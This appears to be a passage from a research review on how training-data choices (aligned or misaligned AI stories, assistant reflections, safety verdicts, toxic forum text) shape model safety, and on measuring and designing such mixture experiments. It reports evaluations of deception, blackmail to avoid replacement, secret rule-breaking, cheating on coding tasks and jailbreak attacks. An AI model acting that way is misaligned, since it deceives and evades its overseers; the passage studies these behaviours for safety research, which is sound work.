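Tice and colleagues' models were too weak for tests in which a model uses tools or works through a long task. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a test on a model about the size of o4-mini, the company's small reasoning model from 2025. After pretraining, one version trained on 230,000 of the aligned documents, about 340 million tokens. Another trained on as many misaligned documents, and a third skipped this step. All three then went through supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions whose answers can be checked automatically. OpenAI left out safety training because it could have hidden or amplified the effect of the documents.

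On the original two-option questions, the model trained with aligned text did best of the three and the one trained with misaligned text did worst, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three models made far fewer misaligned choices than the 6.9-billion-parameter models.

This order did not hold in more realistic tests. OpenAI ran seven evaluations of chat behaviour, including tests of deception in situations taken from real ChatGPT conversations and of compliance with the company's published rules for its models. The aligned-text and misaligned-text models scored about the same on five. The aligned-text model did better in a scenario where it could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, and the misaligned-text model did better on a benchmark of difficult decisions about human well-being. OpenAI also ran agentic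 tests, where the model takes a series of actions, to look for secret rule-breaking and for cheating on impossible coding problems. The three models' average scores on these tests did not differ significantly.

On every chat evaluation, both models with extra documents did at least as well as the one without. OpenAI suggests that training on text about AI misbehaviour may make the issue more salient to a model, however the stories end, so that it learns good behaviour faster during reinforcement learning. The experiment can't test this explanation because no version trained on 340 million tokens of unrelated text. The result also doesn't rule out the larger claim about pretraining, because OpenAI inserted only one kind of document at one late point. OpenAI says a larger amount or earlier insertion might work better.

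### How easily finetuning overrides midtraining

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) included the missing control, a set of midtraining documents about unrelated things with as many tokens as the documents about AI. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher chooses one of five ships for a trading run. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and another described dispatchers who maximize profit. Because the world is fictional, earlier pretraining can't have taught the model which rules to prefer.

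The largest model had about 110 billion parameters and trained on 190 million tokens of midtraining text. After general instruction training, the researchers finetuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit both favored the same ship. When tested on cases where the two conflicted, the version midtrained on charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the version midtrained on profit documents chose profit 92% of the time. Midtraining can therefore determine which motive a model learns from ambiguous examples.

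The effect was easy to undo. Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit over the charter cut the charter model's rate from 90% to 13%. In conversation, this model could still recall the charter and endorsed it about as often as before, so an evaluation limited to questions about its values would have missed the change.

Midtraining also did little for rules that finetuning left out. In one experiment, the finetuning examples clearly favoured the charter but demonstrated only five of its seven rules. For the other two, charter documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. The gain was smaller when the midtraining documents described these two rules without showing a dispatcher following them.

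Like OpenAI, Baines and colleagues saw the effect weaken under reinforcement learning. In a 26-billion-parameter model that answered without reasoning first, charter documents gave an uplift of 34% over the control after supervised finetuning, but only 8% after reinforcement learning. When they let the model reason, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still picked the cheapest ship.

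### An assistant's comments on ordinary text

The documents in these experiments describe AI systems from the outside, and most are added late in training. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) instead added comments in the future assistant's voice to ordinary text from the start. They wrote a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty and personal autonomy, then used a language model to write a short first-person reflection on each of about 10% of the pretraining documents. The reflections averaged 53 tokens, often cited an article, and made up only 0.55% of the tokens. Half of the annotated text came from documents that a classifier had rated harmful, and the other half was harmless.

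The main models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. One trained without reflections, one had them throughout, one only in the final stage, and one in both. For the fifth, a filtered model, the researchers avoided the resampling problem by leaving harmful documents in the data and excluding their tokens from the loss. The filtered model therefore processed the same batches as the others without learning to predict the harmful text. However, the classifier used for filtering was crude. When a stronger model later checked 975 documents that the classifier had rated severely harmful, it confirmed the rating for 2.7% and judged 61% harmless. The filtered model's results therefore provide little evidence about what accurate filtering would do.

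All five models then trained on the same 300,000 conversations, with answers rewritten to suit the constitution. The researchers tested them in three ways:

- On 678 questions with four options, only one of which fits the constitution, the model with reflections throughout scored 66.7% and the one without 55.2%. Guessing gives 25%.
- On moral dilemmas that the training text did not target, the model with reflections throughout chose the risky action 18.2 points less often than the one without. Reflections only in the final stage brought no such improvement.
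- Against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into complying with harmful requests, all the models with reflections did better than the two without. Late reflections worked at least as well as early ones.

These differences were small before post-training. The first two models differed by 2.8 points on the constitution questions, which was not statistically significant, and by 2.8 points on the dilemmas. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the advantage of aligned text shrank from 36 points before post-training to 22 after. Minder and colleagues attribute the growth in their results to persona binding, in which post-training attaches the assistant to a character the model learned in pretraining. In support of this, early reflections produced the large gain on the dilemmas only with the rewritten answers, not with the original answers to the same prompts.

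The researchers also varied the share of safety prompts in post-training over 0%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 60%, with ordinary prompts making up the rest of the 300,000 conversations. Jailbreak success dropped steeply between 0% and 5% and changed little after that. The share had little effect on the constitution questions and the dilemmas, where the models with early reflections led at every setting. But even at 0%, a generator following the constitution still wrote the answers to ordinary prompts. The sweep therefore shows that the effect of early reflections doesn't depend on safety prompts in post-training, but not that it would survive any kind of post-training.

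In some ablations, the researchers changed one part of the method at a time, which addresses the missing control in Tice and colleagues' work. Replacing the reflections with neutral summaries gave results close to the ordinary model's on the constitution questions, so extra synthetic text alone was not enough to improve them much. The researchers ran these ablations only on models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. At that size, early reflections improved results on the dilemmas by only 2.2 points, so a small proxy experiment would have missed almost all of the effect.

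The comparison of early and late reflections does not isolate the effect of timing. The reflections were matched exactly, unlike Tice and colleagues' documents, but the late version replaced the normal final stage of pretraining with one that took nearly three times as many steps and trained only on reflections. The confidence intervals also leave out variation between training runs.

Further training on 60,000 examples about chemistry raised the success rate of plain harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60% across all the models, and early reflections gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 of the old safety examples brought the rate back to about 2%. The models with early reflections still did better on the constitution questions and the dilemmas.

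### Safety verdicts between passages

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) added safety verdicts to the training text, which are much simpler than moral reflections. They split 100 billion tokens of educational web text into passages of up to 100 words, and a small classifier inserted a verdict after each one, either "safe" or "unsafe" with a category. They put an end-of-text marker after each unsafe verdict, so the model learned to stop there. The aim was for the model to check its own answers as it wrote them.

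Their 1.7-billion-parameter models cover all four combinations of verdicts in pretraining and post-training. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests under attack. In the first column, the attacker supplies the opening characters of a harmful answer. In the other two, which differ in the set of requests used, a program searches for a string of text that gets past the model's refusals.

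| Verdicts in pretraining | Verdicts in post-training | Supplied opening | Search, DirectHarm4 | Search, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 64% | 21% | 36% |
| Yes | No | 65% | 22% | 60% |
| No | Yes | 18% | 5% | 7% |
| Yes | Yes | 7% | 3% | 2% |

Using verdicts in pretraining alone made no difference to two of the outcomes and made the third worse. When post-training also used them, the same pretraining text cut the remaining failures by two fifths to four fifths. The researchers could detect this interaction, where the effect of one choice depends on another, only by training all four combinations. Before post-training, the base model with verdicts failed 2.9% of the time on a separate test of harmful completions, compared with 9.9% for the one without, but post-training in the usual format removed this benefit.

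The ranking held for models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. It depended on the developer keeping some control over later finetuning, by mixing in some of the original examples and prompting the model to start with a verdict. After finetuning on harmful examples, the failure rate was 7% with these measures and 79.5% without them.

Li, Tang and colleagues also used an invented world of drugs and symptoms to show a limit of filtering. They removed every text that went from a harmful symptom to a drug that causes it, but kept texts that listed each drug's effects. The small model could still use those lists to infer which drug causes a harmful symptom, and it answered 31% of harmful requests when the attacker supplied the first word. Removing all mention of harmful symptoms nearly stopped these answers, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73% to 54%.

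### Comparing the results

The experimental results are most consistent on the role of post-training. Text from pretraining or midtraining had the largest effects when later training used the same format or expressed the same values. The effects shrank when later training was about something else, as in OpenAI's test, and a few contradictory examples could reverse them.

The studies agree less about timing. Text inserted late changed the behavior of Tice and colleagues' base models most, while early reflections improved the values of Minder and colleagues' post-trained models more than late ones did. The negative results from OpenAI and from Baines and colleagues concern only late insertion, so they don't contradict the case for starting early. Nobody has yet tested whether the effects of early reflections or early documents survive the kind of reinforcement learning that weakened the effects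 of late ones.

Effect sizes can't be ranked across studies because the tests differ. Random guessing scores 50% on Tice and colleagues' two-option questions and 25% on the constitution questions. Some of the moral dilemmas have two risky options, so even a perfectly cautious model could not score zero. Minder and colleagues count most jailbreaks as successful if any of five answers is harmful, which gives higher rates than judging a single answer. Another test measures whether a model chooses a cheap ship in an invented world, a choice that harms nobody. The only direct link between any two of these studies is OpenAI's reuse of the two-option questions, on which their results agree. Running all the released models on the same tests would take very little compute compared with training them.

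Most of these experiments also compare some added text with none, so they test only two amounts. Baines and colleagues instead varied midtraining from 1 million to 1 billion tokens. Large changes in that amount affected behaviour less than small changes in the finetuning examples did. An experiment that maps the effect of text about AI would therefore need to vary the share of that text in pretraining and the content of post-training together.

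## Which outcomes should be measured, and at which stage of training?

To fit a response surface, researchers need to express "safety" as a number for each trained model, and that number has to mean roughly the same thing for a small proxy model as for the target model. Toxicity is a good test case because people use the word for several quantities that can move in opposite directions.

### Three things called toxicity

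Researchers can measure how often a model writes toxic text, how well it recognises such text, and how easily an intervention stops the model from writing it. In the 4chan experiment, Li and colleagues found that all three increased as the share of forum text rose from zero to 10%. The first change is bad and the other two are good, so a single combined score could have stayed the same even though all three outcomes changed.

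To measure what a model writes, researchers usually have it continue a fixed set of prompts and score each continuation with a classifier. This works for models of almost any size, since a model can produce insults without being able to follow instructions. Researchers can report the average score or the share of continuations that score above a threshold, often 0.5. The average keeps more information, because it reflects changes that don't cross the threshold, such as a rise from 0.1 to 0.4.

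Recognition is harder to measure in small models. Asking a model whether a statement is toxic also tests whether it can understand the question. A probe on the activations avoids this problem, but it only shows that the activations contain the information, and the model may not use it.

Misaligned choices should also be measured both with and without an instruction to behave well. Tice and colleagues tested post-trained models with and without an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The instruction barely changed the rate of misaligned choices in their unfiltered model, from 35% to 34%, but lowered it from 44% to 19% in Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model included for comparison. Llama 2 7B did worse than the unfiltered model without the instruction and much better with it, so a test with only one of these prompts would have missed the change in ranking.

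### Steerability is a curve

Let b(α) be the amount of unwanted behaviour at steering strength α, and L(α) the loss on ordinary text. As α increases, b usually falls and L rises. Plotting b against the rise in L shows what each reduction costs, and that curve is the model's steerability. To get one number out of it, set a limit ε on the rise in loss and take the best result within the limit:

T(ε) = the lowest b(α) for which L(α) − L(0) ≤ ε

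The table applies this to the 4chan experiment, with straight-line interpolation where none of the three tested strengths hits the limit exactly.

| Allowed rise in loss | Toxigen, 0% forum text | Toxigen, 10% | Real Toxicity Prompts, 0% | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| 0.12 | 28.3 | 12.6 | 20.4 | 17.5 |
| 0.28 | 19.8 | 7.5 | 13.3 | 13.3 |

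On Real Toxicity Prompts, the toxic mixture's advantage shrinks from almost five points to nothing as the limit loosens. The better mixture therefore depends on the limit, so researchers should choose the limit before they see the scores. They should also test more than three strengths, which requires no extra training. The curves flatten out, so straight lines between distant points make a model look slightly more toxic than it is.

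T(ε) measures the level of toxicity rather than the reduction, and the two can lead to different conclusions. At a rise of 0.28, both models end at 13.3 on Real Toxicity Prompts, but toxicity fell by 33 points in the model with forum text and by 18 in the clean one. The reduction is the right measure for studying why steering works, but the level matters more for deciding what to train on, because a model can show a larger reduction just by starting out more toxic.

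Comparing models at a single steering strength can mislead in either case. Li and colleagues also attacked their models with an automated search for text that gets past safeguards. Under strong steering, the attack succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the model with 10% forum text. With 200 prompts, that difference is only about one and a half standard errors. Strong steering had also damaged the second model far more, and a badly damaged model may fail to comply because it writes poorly. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), in which steering severely damaged two models' abilities, lists its use of a single strength as a limitation for the same reason.

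The same α can also change activations a lot in one model and only a little in another, relative to their typical size, because that size differs between models. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) divides the length of the added vector by the typical length of the activations at that layer. This makes strengths easier to compare, but it doesn't replace measuring the damage.

Raj's main method is close to T(ε), with test accuracy in place of loss. For four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, Raj looked for the strength that changed the behaviour most while lowering scores by at most 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on any of three ability tests. Raj then tested the same setting on new questions. With a 1-point limit, 9 of 24 settings passed on both behaviour and ability, compared with 40 of 55 with a 3-point limit. The behaviour change nearly always held up. Most failures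 came from the ability tests, partly because it is hard to confirm a drop as small as one point with 1,200 to 1,500 questions.

The settings with a 3-point limit also lowered accuracy by an average of 10 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that was not among the three protected tests. Raj used only 64 of its problems, so the result for any one model is rough, but a mixture experiment should still track more than one kind of ability. There is no standard limit. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) uses a far looser one, accepting any strength that keeps at least 80% of the original ability score.

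### Signal and noise

Researchers often have several candidate measures of the same property. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, offer a cheap way to compare them. They take models of similar size trained on different data and calculate

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score

noise = standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints / its average score

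Measuring the noise between a model's checkpoints requires no extra training runs, because checkpoints are versions of the model saved during training. Suppose five mixtures score between 20 and 30 on toxicity, and each model's score varies with a standard deviation of 1 over its last checkpoints. The signal-to-noise ratio is then about 10.

Heineman and colleagues tested whether this ratio predicts decision accuracy, the share of dataset pairs that rank in the same order at small scale and at target scale. With 25 datasets and a target size of 1 billion parameters, the ratio and decision accuracy had a correlation of 0.79 across benchmarks. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy well. In a separate test, they used small models to predict the score of a 13-billion-parameter model, and the errors tended to be larger on noisier benchmarks (a correlation of 0.65).

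They also found ways to improve the ratio. Averaging each model's score over its last checkpoints raised decision accuracy on the 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%. On MMLU, using only the 16 subjects with the best ratios worked better than using all 57, so adding questions doesn't always help. *Olmo 3* describes a similar policy of enlarging noisy tests or dropping them. Dropping noisy tests is riskier for safety, where a measure may be noisy because the behaviour is rare, and rare behaviour can be the most serious.

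If 25 models were equally good and their scores differed only by normally distributed noise, the gap between the highest and lowest would still average about 3.9 standard deviations, so even a useless measure would have a ratio of about 3.9. For models with 1 billion parameters, the ratio was 1.2 for accuracy on GSM8K and 1.9 on Minerva MATH, a harder mathematics test. Using models with 150 million parameters to predict the larger models' rankings gave decision accuracies of 46% and 51%, no better than chance, probably because those rankings were mostly noise.

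The ratio also depends on which models are included. Including an extreme mixture, such as 25% forum text, widens the spread and makes any toxicity measure look better, so candidate measures should be compared on the same models. A high ratio also doesn't show that a measure is valid. Counting swear words would probably give an excellent ratio in the 4chan experiment but miss insults that contain no swear words. All 30 of Heineman and colleagues' benchmarks test knowledge, mathematics or code, so nobody yet knows how well the ratio predicts decision accuracy for safety measures.

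### Probabilities instead of right-or-wrong scores

Suppose the probability that a model gives to a correct answer rises from 0.01% to 1%. The model still gets the question wrong, so its accuracy doesn't change, but the probability is now a hundred times higher. Heineman and colleagues capture such changes with bits per byte:

bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the correct answer) / length of the answer in bytes

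For a ten-byte answer, this improvement lowers the score from 1.33 to 0.66. Switching to bits per byte improved decision accuracy on 90% of the benchmarks, with the largest gains where small models almost never produce a correct answer. On Minerva MATH, decision accuracy rose from 51% to 90%. But on SQuAD, a reading test, the switch increased the error in predicting the 13-billion-parameter model's performance from 7.6% to 27.8%.

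For a question with a misaligned option and an aligned one, the equivalent measure is the probability of the misaligned option divided by the combined probability of both. This shows a shift from 10% to 40%, which a count of chosen answers would miss. But it excludes everything else the model might write, including a refusal to choose.

Raj's results show how much the question format can matter. On two-option questions, steering changed the probabilities in the intended direction for most behaviours. Raj also had the models answer 24 open questions per behaviour, and another model rated the answers from 0 to 4. For sycophancy, the average ratings also moved in the intended direction, from 2.29 unsteered to 1.35 when steered down and 2.77 when steered up. For hallucination, the average rose from 1.86 unsteered to about 2.08 when steered in either direction.

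To measure toxicity, comparing the probabilities a model assigns to toxic and harmless sentences in the same style is fairer than using a fixed set of toxic sentences alone. A model trained on forum posts assigns higher probability to all slang, including friendly slang. For any such measure, researchers should also generate text from at least some of the models and check that the results rank the mixtures in the same order.

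### Classifiers and judges

The Perspective API was the standard toxicity classifier for years, and Li and colleagues used it too. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs it, will keep it running until 31 December 2026 and won't help users migrate, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody will be able to score new mixtures on the same scale as those in the 4chan experiment.

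That scale was never entirely fixed. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that Jigsaw retrained the classifier without version numbers. When other researchers rescored Real Toxicity Prompts with a later version, the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%, and the ranking of 37 language models changed. A mixture experiment should therefore use one version of a classifier for all its models and save every continuation so that others can rescore them later.

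Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or classifiers with downloadable weights and clear version numbers. They have also published Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, which researchers can compare with the scores from a replacement for Perspective.

They warn against using one classifier both to filter training data and to grade the resulting models, because its mistakes then go unnoticed. The main 4chan comparison avoids this because its toxic text came from a forum rather than being selected by a classifier. But in the rival method that Li and colleagues tested, labelling training text by toxicity, Perspective both supplied the labels and graded the models, which may have made the models look less toxic than they were.

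Mixture experiments are especially exposed to errors that differ between models. If p is the true rate of toxic text, the classifier reports

reported rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

where TPR is the share of toxic texts it catches and FPR the share of harmless texts it wrongly flags. With a true rate of 10%, a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 2%, the reported rate is 9.8%. If a second model writes more slang, and this raises the FPR to 6%, the reported rate is 13.4% although its true rate is the same. If both error rates were equal for all models, the order would stay correct and only the gaps would shrink.

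Some evidence suggests that classifiers' error rates depend on vocabulary. In *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026) rewrote prompts to fit subjects such as finance and chemical engineering while trying to keep them equally harmful. Perspective then flagged fewer of the models' answers, though the models may also have written milder ones. Classifiers also detect different things. One of the four in this study detects refusals and another detects hate speech, but papers may call either result "harmfulness".

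Many researchers now use a language model as the judge. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.72 with human toxicity labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For game stream messages, *Toxicity in Twitch Chats* (2026) reports 0.53 between model and humans and 0.55 among the humans, so some of the disagreement is about what counts as toxic.

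But a judge that agrees well with human labels on one set of texts may not do so on another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges validated on one model's outputs did worse on other models' outputs. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's TPR and FPR into the estimate. However, according to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), such corrections can fail when the texts used to measure the judge's errors differ from the texts under test. The safest approach is to have people label a random sample of outputs from each mixture, or at least from the mixtures that differ most.

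### Models too small for the question

A model that doesn't understand a two-option question will pick the misaligned answer about half the time. If a model understands a share c of the questions, chooses the misaligned option in a share m of those, and guesses on the rest, its score is

c × m + (1 − c) × 0.5

If m is 10%, a model that understands 30% of the questions scores 38%, and one that understands 90% scores 14%. A mixture that only improved reading comprehension would therefore appear to improve alignment a lot. This is a floor effect, where a test is too hard to show differences in the property it is meant to measure.

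Tice and colleagues found something similar with a personality test. Their filtered model, which had read almost nothing about AI, scored higher than the unfiltered one on traits such as psychopathy. Two of the four answers to each question indicate the trait, so guessing gives a score of 50%. They concluded that the filtered model scored higher probably because it didn't know how an AI system should behave and was closer to guessing, not because it had a darker personality.

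Harmless questions in the same format are a simple way to check that a model can handle the format. If it can't reliably pick the sensible answer to an everyday problem, its answers about deceiving developers mean little. Tice and colleagues also included a billion tokens of multiple-choice practice in midtraining so that their models would know the format. This practice has to be the same for every mixture, or it becomes another difference between them.

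Wording and layout also affect scores, so Tice and colleagues averaged over four layouts and both answer orders. If a model strongly favours one position, this averaging pulls its score towards 50%, so researchers should report how strong that preference is alongside the result.

### Before or after post-training

A base model's score measures its behavior before post-training. The score after post-training also depends on how much post-training reduces it, and a source of text can increase both the base score and the reduction. In the 4chan experiment, including 10% forum text made the base model more toxic than the one trained on the clean mixture. But its Toxigen score fell by 22 points between the base model and the version trained with DPO, compared with less than 3 points for the clean mixture, so it ended up less toxic than the clean model.

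A score taken partway through post-training can also be misleading. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took copies of a partly trained 1-billion-parameter model and trained each on a different final 500 million tokens of pretraining data. One copy was trained on ordinary web text, and another on harmful scenarios with critiques of unsafe answers. After the same supervised finetuning, the two scored within about a point of each other on refusals, ability and instruction following. After the same DPO training, the rate of refusing harmful requests fell by 32 percentage points in the copy trained on web text and by 24 in the copy trained on safety text.

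Lu and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot" near the start. This crude method agreed with a separate classifier on 97 to 99% of responses. The rate of false refusals was also almost the same for both copies, which matters more for a comparison. But the three seeds varied only the finetuning, DPO and evaluation, so the error margins may leave out variation from the pretraining step.

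The right stage depends on what the researchers want to claim. They should test the base model to learn what a source of text teaches it, and the post-trained model if they want to advise a developer. If the weights will be publicly released, they should also test the model after further finetuning. Sam and colleagues tested at all three points and used harmless mathematics problems for the further finetuning. Saving the model after every stage keeps the extra work small, since most of it is evaluation.

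Post-training needs the same care as the mixture. DPO with UltraFeedback, a collection of preferred and rejected answers, made Li and colleagues' models less toxic but made Lu and colleagues' models refuse fewer harmful requests. In Tice and colleagues' study, post-training raised misaligned choices from 9% to 13% in the model given aligned text throughout training. They suggest this happened because their safety data dealt mostly with misuse and toxicity, while their test was about deception and power-seeking.

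Researchers should choose the post-training recipe (the data, settings and length) before they see any results, and use it for every mixture. Otherwise, they could keep adjusting the recipe until the expected difference appears, or tune it more carefully for one mixture than for another. A fixed recipe makes the comparison fair, but the result may hold only for that recipe. To check, they can post-train each mixture's model with two or more recipes, such as one with safety examples and one without, and see whether the mixtures rank in the same order.

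## Which mixtures should be trained?

The choice of mixtures determines which comparisons an experiment can make. Suppose a laboratory trains its models on 20 billion tokens, 80% from web pages and 20% from a moderated forum. It wants to know what happens when posts from an abusive forum make up 10% of the text. There are at least four ways to get there (all numbers in billions of tokens):

| Mixture | Web | Moderated posts | Toxic posts | Total |
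|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 20.0 |
| Toxic posts replace web pages | 14.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 20.0 |
| Toxic posts replace moderated posts | 16.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 20.0 |
| Both other sources shrink in proportion | 14.4 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 20.0 |
| Toxic posts come on top | 16.0 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 22.2 |

If toxic forum posts replace web pages, forum text rises from 20% to 30% of the mixture. If the model then becomes ruder, the cause may be the insults or just the informal style of forums. Replacing moderated forum posts instead keeps forum text at 20%, so the main change is how abusive that text is.

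Shrinking the other sources in proportion suits a laboratory that wants to keep the rest of its mixture as it is. If the toxic share goes from r to t, every other share is multiplied by (1 − t)/(1 − r), which is 0.9 here. Chen and colleagues used the same idea to reduce the number of proxy runs needed when a developer adds or changes sources. They froze the ratios among the unchanged sources and recomputed only those sources' combined weight. Over five such updates, this kept 95% of the gain from a full recomputation with 74% fewer proxy runs. It works less well when the frozen and the changed sources affect the same abilities, because the best ratios among the frozen sources may then shift. A toxicity experiment with frozen ratios has the same weakness because it can't show whether toxic posts matter more in a mixture with little other conversation.

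Adding toxic posts without removing other data is the natural test for a developer who already has the posts and is deciding whether to filter them out. The mixtures in the last two rows have the same shares but different run lengths, so training a model on each would separate the effect of the shares from the effect of the longer run. The 4chan experiment can't separate these effects.

In *LinMix*, Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026) make a similar distinction between the effect of adding a piece of text to a training set and the effect of using it in place of something else within a fixed budget. They point out that data mixing concerns the second effect. The two can differ, because the same posts could be harmful as an addition but harmless as a replacement for something worse.

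### Matched control text

Moderated posts are a matched control for toxic ones. A good control has the same number of tokens as the toxic text it replaces and differs from it only in the property under study. The two should therefore match in document length, topic, style, timing in training and number of repetitions.

No control matches everything, and the choice of what to match changes the effect that researchers measure. Posts from an abusive forum differ from web pages in format, topic, slang and toxicity, from posts on another forum mostly in topic and toxicity, and from harmless posts on the same board mostly in toxicity. The most useful control depends on the question and is not always the closest match. A developer deciding whether to include the whole forum needs to compare it with web pages, while a researcher studying why toxic text makes models easier to steer needs to compare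 toxic and harmless posts from the same board.

Sorting one board's posts into toxic and harmless piles requires a classifier, and its mistakes make the piles more alike. If a tenth of the posts in each pile belong in the other, the piles' shares of toxic posts differ by 80 percentage points instead of 100. If the effect is proportional to the amount of toxic text, the experiment will then underestimate it by a fifth.

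Another option is to have a language model rewrite the toxic posts politely. This keeps the topics but also gives the posts the style of machine-written text. The same model should therefore also rewrite the toxic version, keeping the insults, so that both versions share that style. Tice and colleagues' aligned and misaligned documents form a pair of this kind, whereas the neutral controls of Minder and colleagues and of Baines and colleagues only test for the effect of extra text in general.

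### Seven points on a triangle

Once researchers know what they want to compare, they have to choose a point on the simplex for each run. The classical designs for this go back to Henry Scheffé's 1958 paper *Experiments with Mixtures*. John Cornell's textbook of the same name is a standard reference.

A simplex-lattice design with q sources and m steps includes every mixture whose shares are multiples of 1/m. The number of such mixtures is

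(m + q − 1)! / (m! (q − 1)!)

Varying the shares of three sources in steps of 50 percentage points gives six mixtures (the three pure sources and the three 50:50 blends). Steps of 25 percentage points give 15.

A simplex-centroid design includes an equal blend of every non-empty subset of the sources, so q sources give 2^q − 1 mixtures. Three sources give seven mixtures, which are the six just described and the equal blend of all three. *Simplex-lattice designs*, a page in NIST's statistics handbook, notes that every point except that centre lies on the boundary of the triangle.

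These designs are small for three sources but grow quickly. For 24 sources, a two-step lattice has 300 mixtures and a full centroid design has almost 17 million. The designs also include mixtures that are of little use to a safety researcher, such as abusive posts alone. Training a model on that mixture would reveal little about a product whose training data is 5% abusive posts, and few forums have enough text for such a run without a lot of repetition.

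Researchers can avoid such mixtures by setting limits. If toxic posts can make up at most 25% of the text, the limit cuts off the top of the triangle and leaves a shape with four corners. The table shows where the seven points go, with shares in the order web, moderated and toxic:

| Point | No limit | Toxic posts capped at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Web only | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| Moderated only | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
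| Toxic only | 0 / 0 / 100 | 75 / 0 / 25 and 0 / 75 / 25 |
| Web and moderated | 50 / 50 / 0 | 50 / 50 / 0 |
| Web and toxic | 50 / 0 / 50 | 87.5 / 0 / 12.5 |
| Moderated and toxic | 0 / 50 / 50 | 0 / 87.5 / 12.5 |
| Centre | 33.3 / 33.3 / 33.3 | 43.75 / 43.75 / 12.5 |
| Middle of the new edge | – | 37.5 / 37.5 / 25 |

The limit replaces the toxic corner with two corners at 25% toxic data, and the new edge between them adds a midpoint, so the design has nine points instead of seven. The toxic share at each point is now 0%, 12.5% or 25%.

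Statisticians call this an extreme-vertices design because it starts from the corners of the region the limits allow. *The Extreme Vertices Design*, a help page for the statistics program JMP, recommends adding points between the corners, as in the table. According to Minitab's *What is an extreme vertices design?*, such a design is often needed when ingredients have both lower and upper limits. Its example is a pancake mix that must contain every ingredient but not too much baking powder.

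Similarly, nobody would build a general language model without web pages. Requiring at least 50% web pages, in addition to the cap on toxic posts, moves the region's corners to 100/0/0, 50/50/0, 75/0/25 and 50/25/25. Someone might really train on any of these four mixtures. However, outcomes differ less between the corners of a smaller region, so random variation between runs hides more of the effect.

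### Precise coefficients or precise predictions

The classical designs give each point equal standing, but researchers can often do better by running some mixtures more often than others. To compare designs, they need to choose a model of the response surface first. For three sources, the second-order Scheffé model has six terms, one for each share and one for each product of two shares:

f(x) = (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₁x₂, x₁x₃, x₂x₃)

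For a design, the information matrix M is the sum of f(x)f(x)ᵀ over all its runs. If every run has the same random variance σ², then

- the variances and covariances of the fitted coefficients are σ²M⁻¹,
- the variance of the predicted outcome for a mixture x is σ² f(x)ᵀM⁻¹f(x).

Neither formula includes the outcomes, so researchers can calculate how precise a design will be before they train anything.

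A D-optimal design makes the determinant of M as large as possible. This gives the smallest joint region of uncertainty for the coefficients. An I-optimal design instead minimizes the average variance of the predictions over all allowed mixtures, which is proportional to

trace(M⁻¹B)

where B is the average of f(x)f(x)ᵀ over those mixtures.

The two criteria lead to different designs even in simple cases. For three sources and the six points of the two-step lattice, the D-optimal design runs every point equally often. *I-optimal design of mixture experiments* (Goos, Jones and Syafitri) gives I-optimal weights, taken from earlier work, that put about 10% of the runs on each pure source and 23% on each 50:50 blend. With 60 runs, the I-optimal design has 6 runs of each pure source and 14 of each blend, while the D-optimal design has 10 of each. The I-optimal design runs the blends more often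 because most of the triangle of possible mixtures lies closer to them than to the corners.

The I-optimal weights improve predictions only modestly here. With n runs, the average prediction variance is 3.80σ²/n for the equal weights and 3.29σ²/n for the I-optimal ones. An I-optimal design with 52 runs would therefore predict as well as 60 runs spread equally.

The choice of criterion matters more when the sources' shares are limited. A first-order coefficient in a Scheffé model is the predicted outcome for a mixture made entirely of one source. If toxic posts are capped at 25%, a mixture of only toxic posts is far outside the region where anyone will train. Karl (2026), in *A Sphericity Filter for Space-Filling Designs in Noisy Experiments*, gives an extreme example from drug formulation, where one ingredient had to stay between 1% and 5%. In an I-optimal design, the variance of that ingredient's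 coefficient was about 100,000 times that of another ingredient's. The high variance did no harm because nobody needed to know how the pure ingredient would behave.

Karl also tested A-optimal designs, which minimize the sum of the coefficients' variances. These designs placed a large share of their runs at those pure ingredients, and across seven settings with limits, their average prediction variance was 1.3 to 3.4 times that of I-optimal designs. The ratio for the D-optimal design in the drug example was lower, at 1.26. I-optimality is the natural choice for mapping toxicity inside a limited region.

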